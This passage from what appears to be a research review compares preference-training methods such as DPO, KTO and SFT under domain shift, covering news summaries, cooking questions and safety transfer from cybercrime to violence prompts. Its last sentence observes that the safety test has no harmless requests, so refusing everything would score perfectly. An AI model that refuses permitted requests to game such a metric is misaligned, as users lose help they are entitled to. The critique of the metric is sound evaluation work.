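| SFT on news | 54.9 (0.30) | 56.8 (0.30) | 56.4 (0.30) | 63.1 (0.31) |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 83.4 (0.07) | 78.5 (0.07) | 83.0 (0.07) | 80.2 (0.25) |

Pseudo-labelling news data with a teacher model raised every method's win rate on news to around 80%, and SFT alone did as well as any preference loss. Most of the benefit came from training on news data. When the same teacher rewrote the Reddit summaries instead, DPO's win rate on news rose only from 58.1% to 62.9%. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled news data worked about as well as all of it.

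Training on pseudo-labels made the summaries less varied. Repeated summaries of the same article became almost identical in meaning under SFT, DPO and KTO. Summaries of unrelated articles converged on one template, starting with "The article discusses" and continuing with what "the author" argues or advises. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries used this template, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with 0.2% after training on Reddit data. SFT showed the same collapse, so it comes from the teacher's text, not the preference loss. GRPO, which trains the model on its own answers, kept more variety.

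KTO seems to preserve diversity better than DPO when both are trained on Reddit data, but Janiak and colleagues found that KTO's answers were the least diverse. The training settings may explain the conflict. Karouzos and colleagues trained KTO with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷, less than a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ they used for DPO. After SFT on both domains, KTO's win rate on Reddit posts was 60.9%, slightly below the 61.6% for SFT alone, so KTO had probably changed the model very little.

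A smaller shift, from engineering questions to cooking questions, seemed to do no harm under the standard judge. Models trained on engineering answers tended to treat roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat, and this judge accepted such answers. When the judge was prompted to expect a cook's advice, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the DPO model trained on pseudo-labelled cooking data rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

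### From cybercrime to violence

The third test used PKU-SafeRLHF. Models were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO as the best choice without pseudo-labels, largely because it scored 76.5% on violence when training started from the base OLMo model, compared with 58.1% for DPO.

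That lead depends on skipping SFT. After SFT on both domains, DPO and KTO scored 65.7% and 65.0% on violence, and DPO was ahead on cybercrime, 82.7% to 70.9%. On Llama, KTO scored 70.5% from the base model but 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime data. The labels were also less clear than those in the study by Janiak and colleagues, because these labels recorded only which of two answers was safer, and both answers could be harmful.

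With pseudo-labelled answers, SFT alone brought OLMo to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. Adding DPO lowered these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between answers can overwrite what SFT taught. This is plausible because the teacher wrote every chosen answer, and a similar setup hurt performance in the APO experiments. But KTO's low learning rate also limited the damage it could do, and ORPO's SFT term kept raising the probability of the safe answers. Running DPO at KTO's learning rate, and again with an SFT term, would show whether the contrast or these training differences explain the gap. The test also contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.
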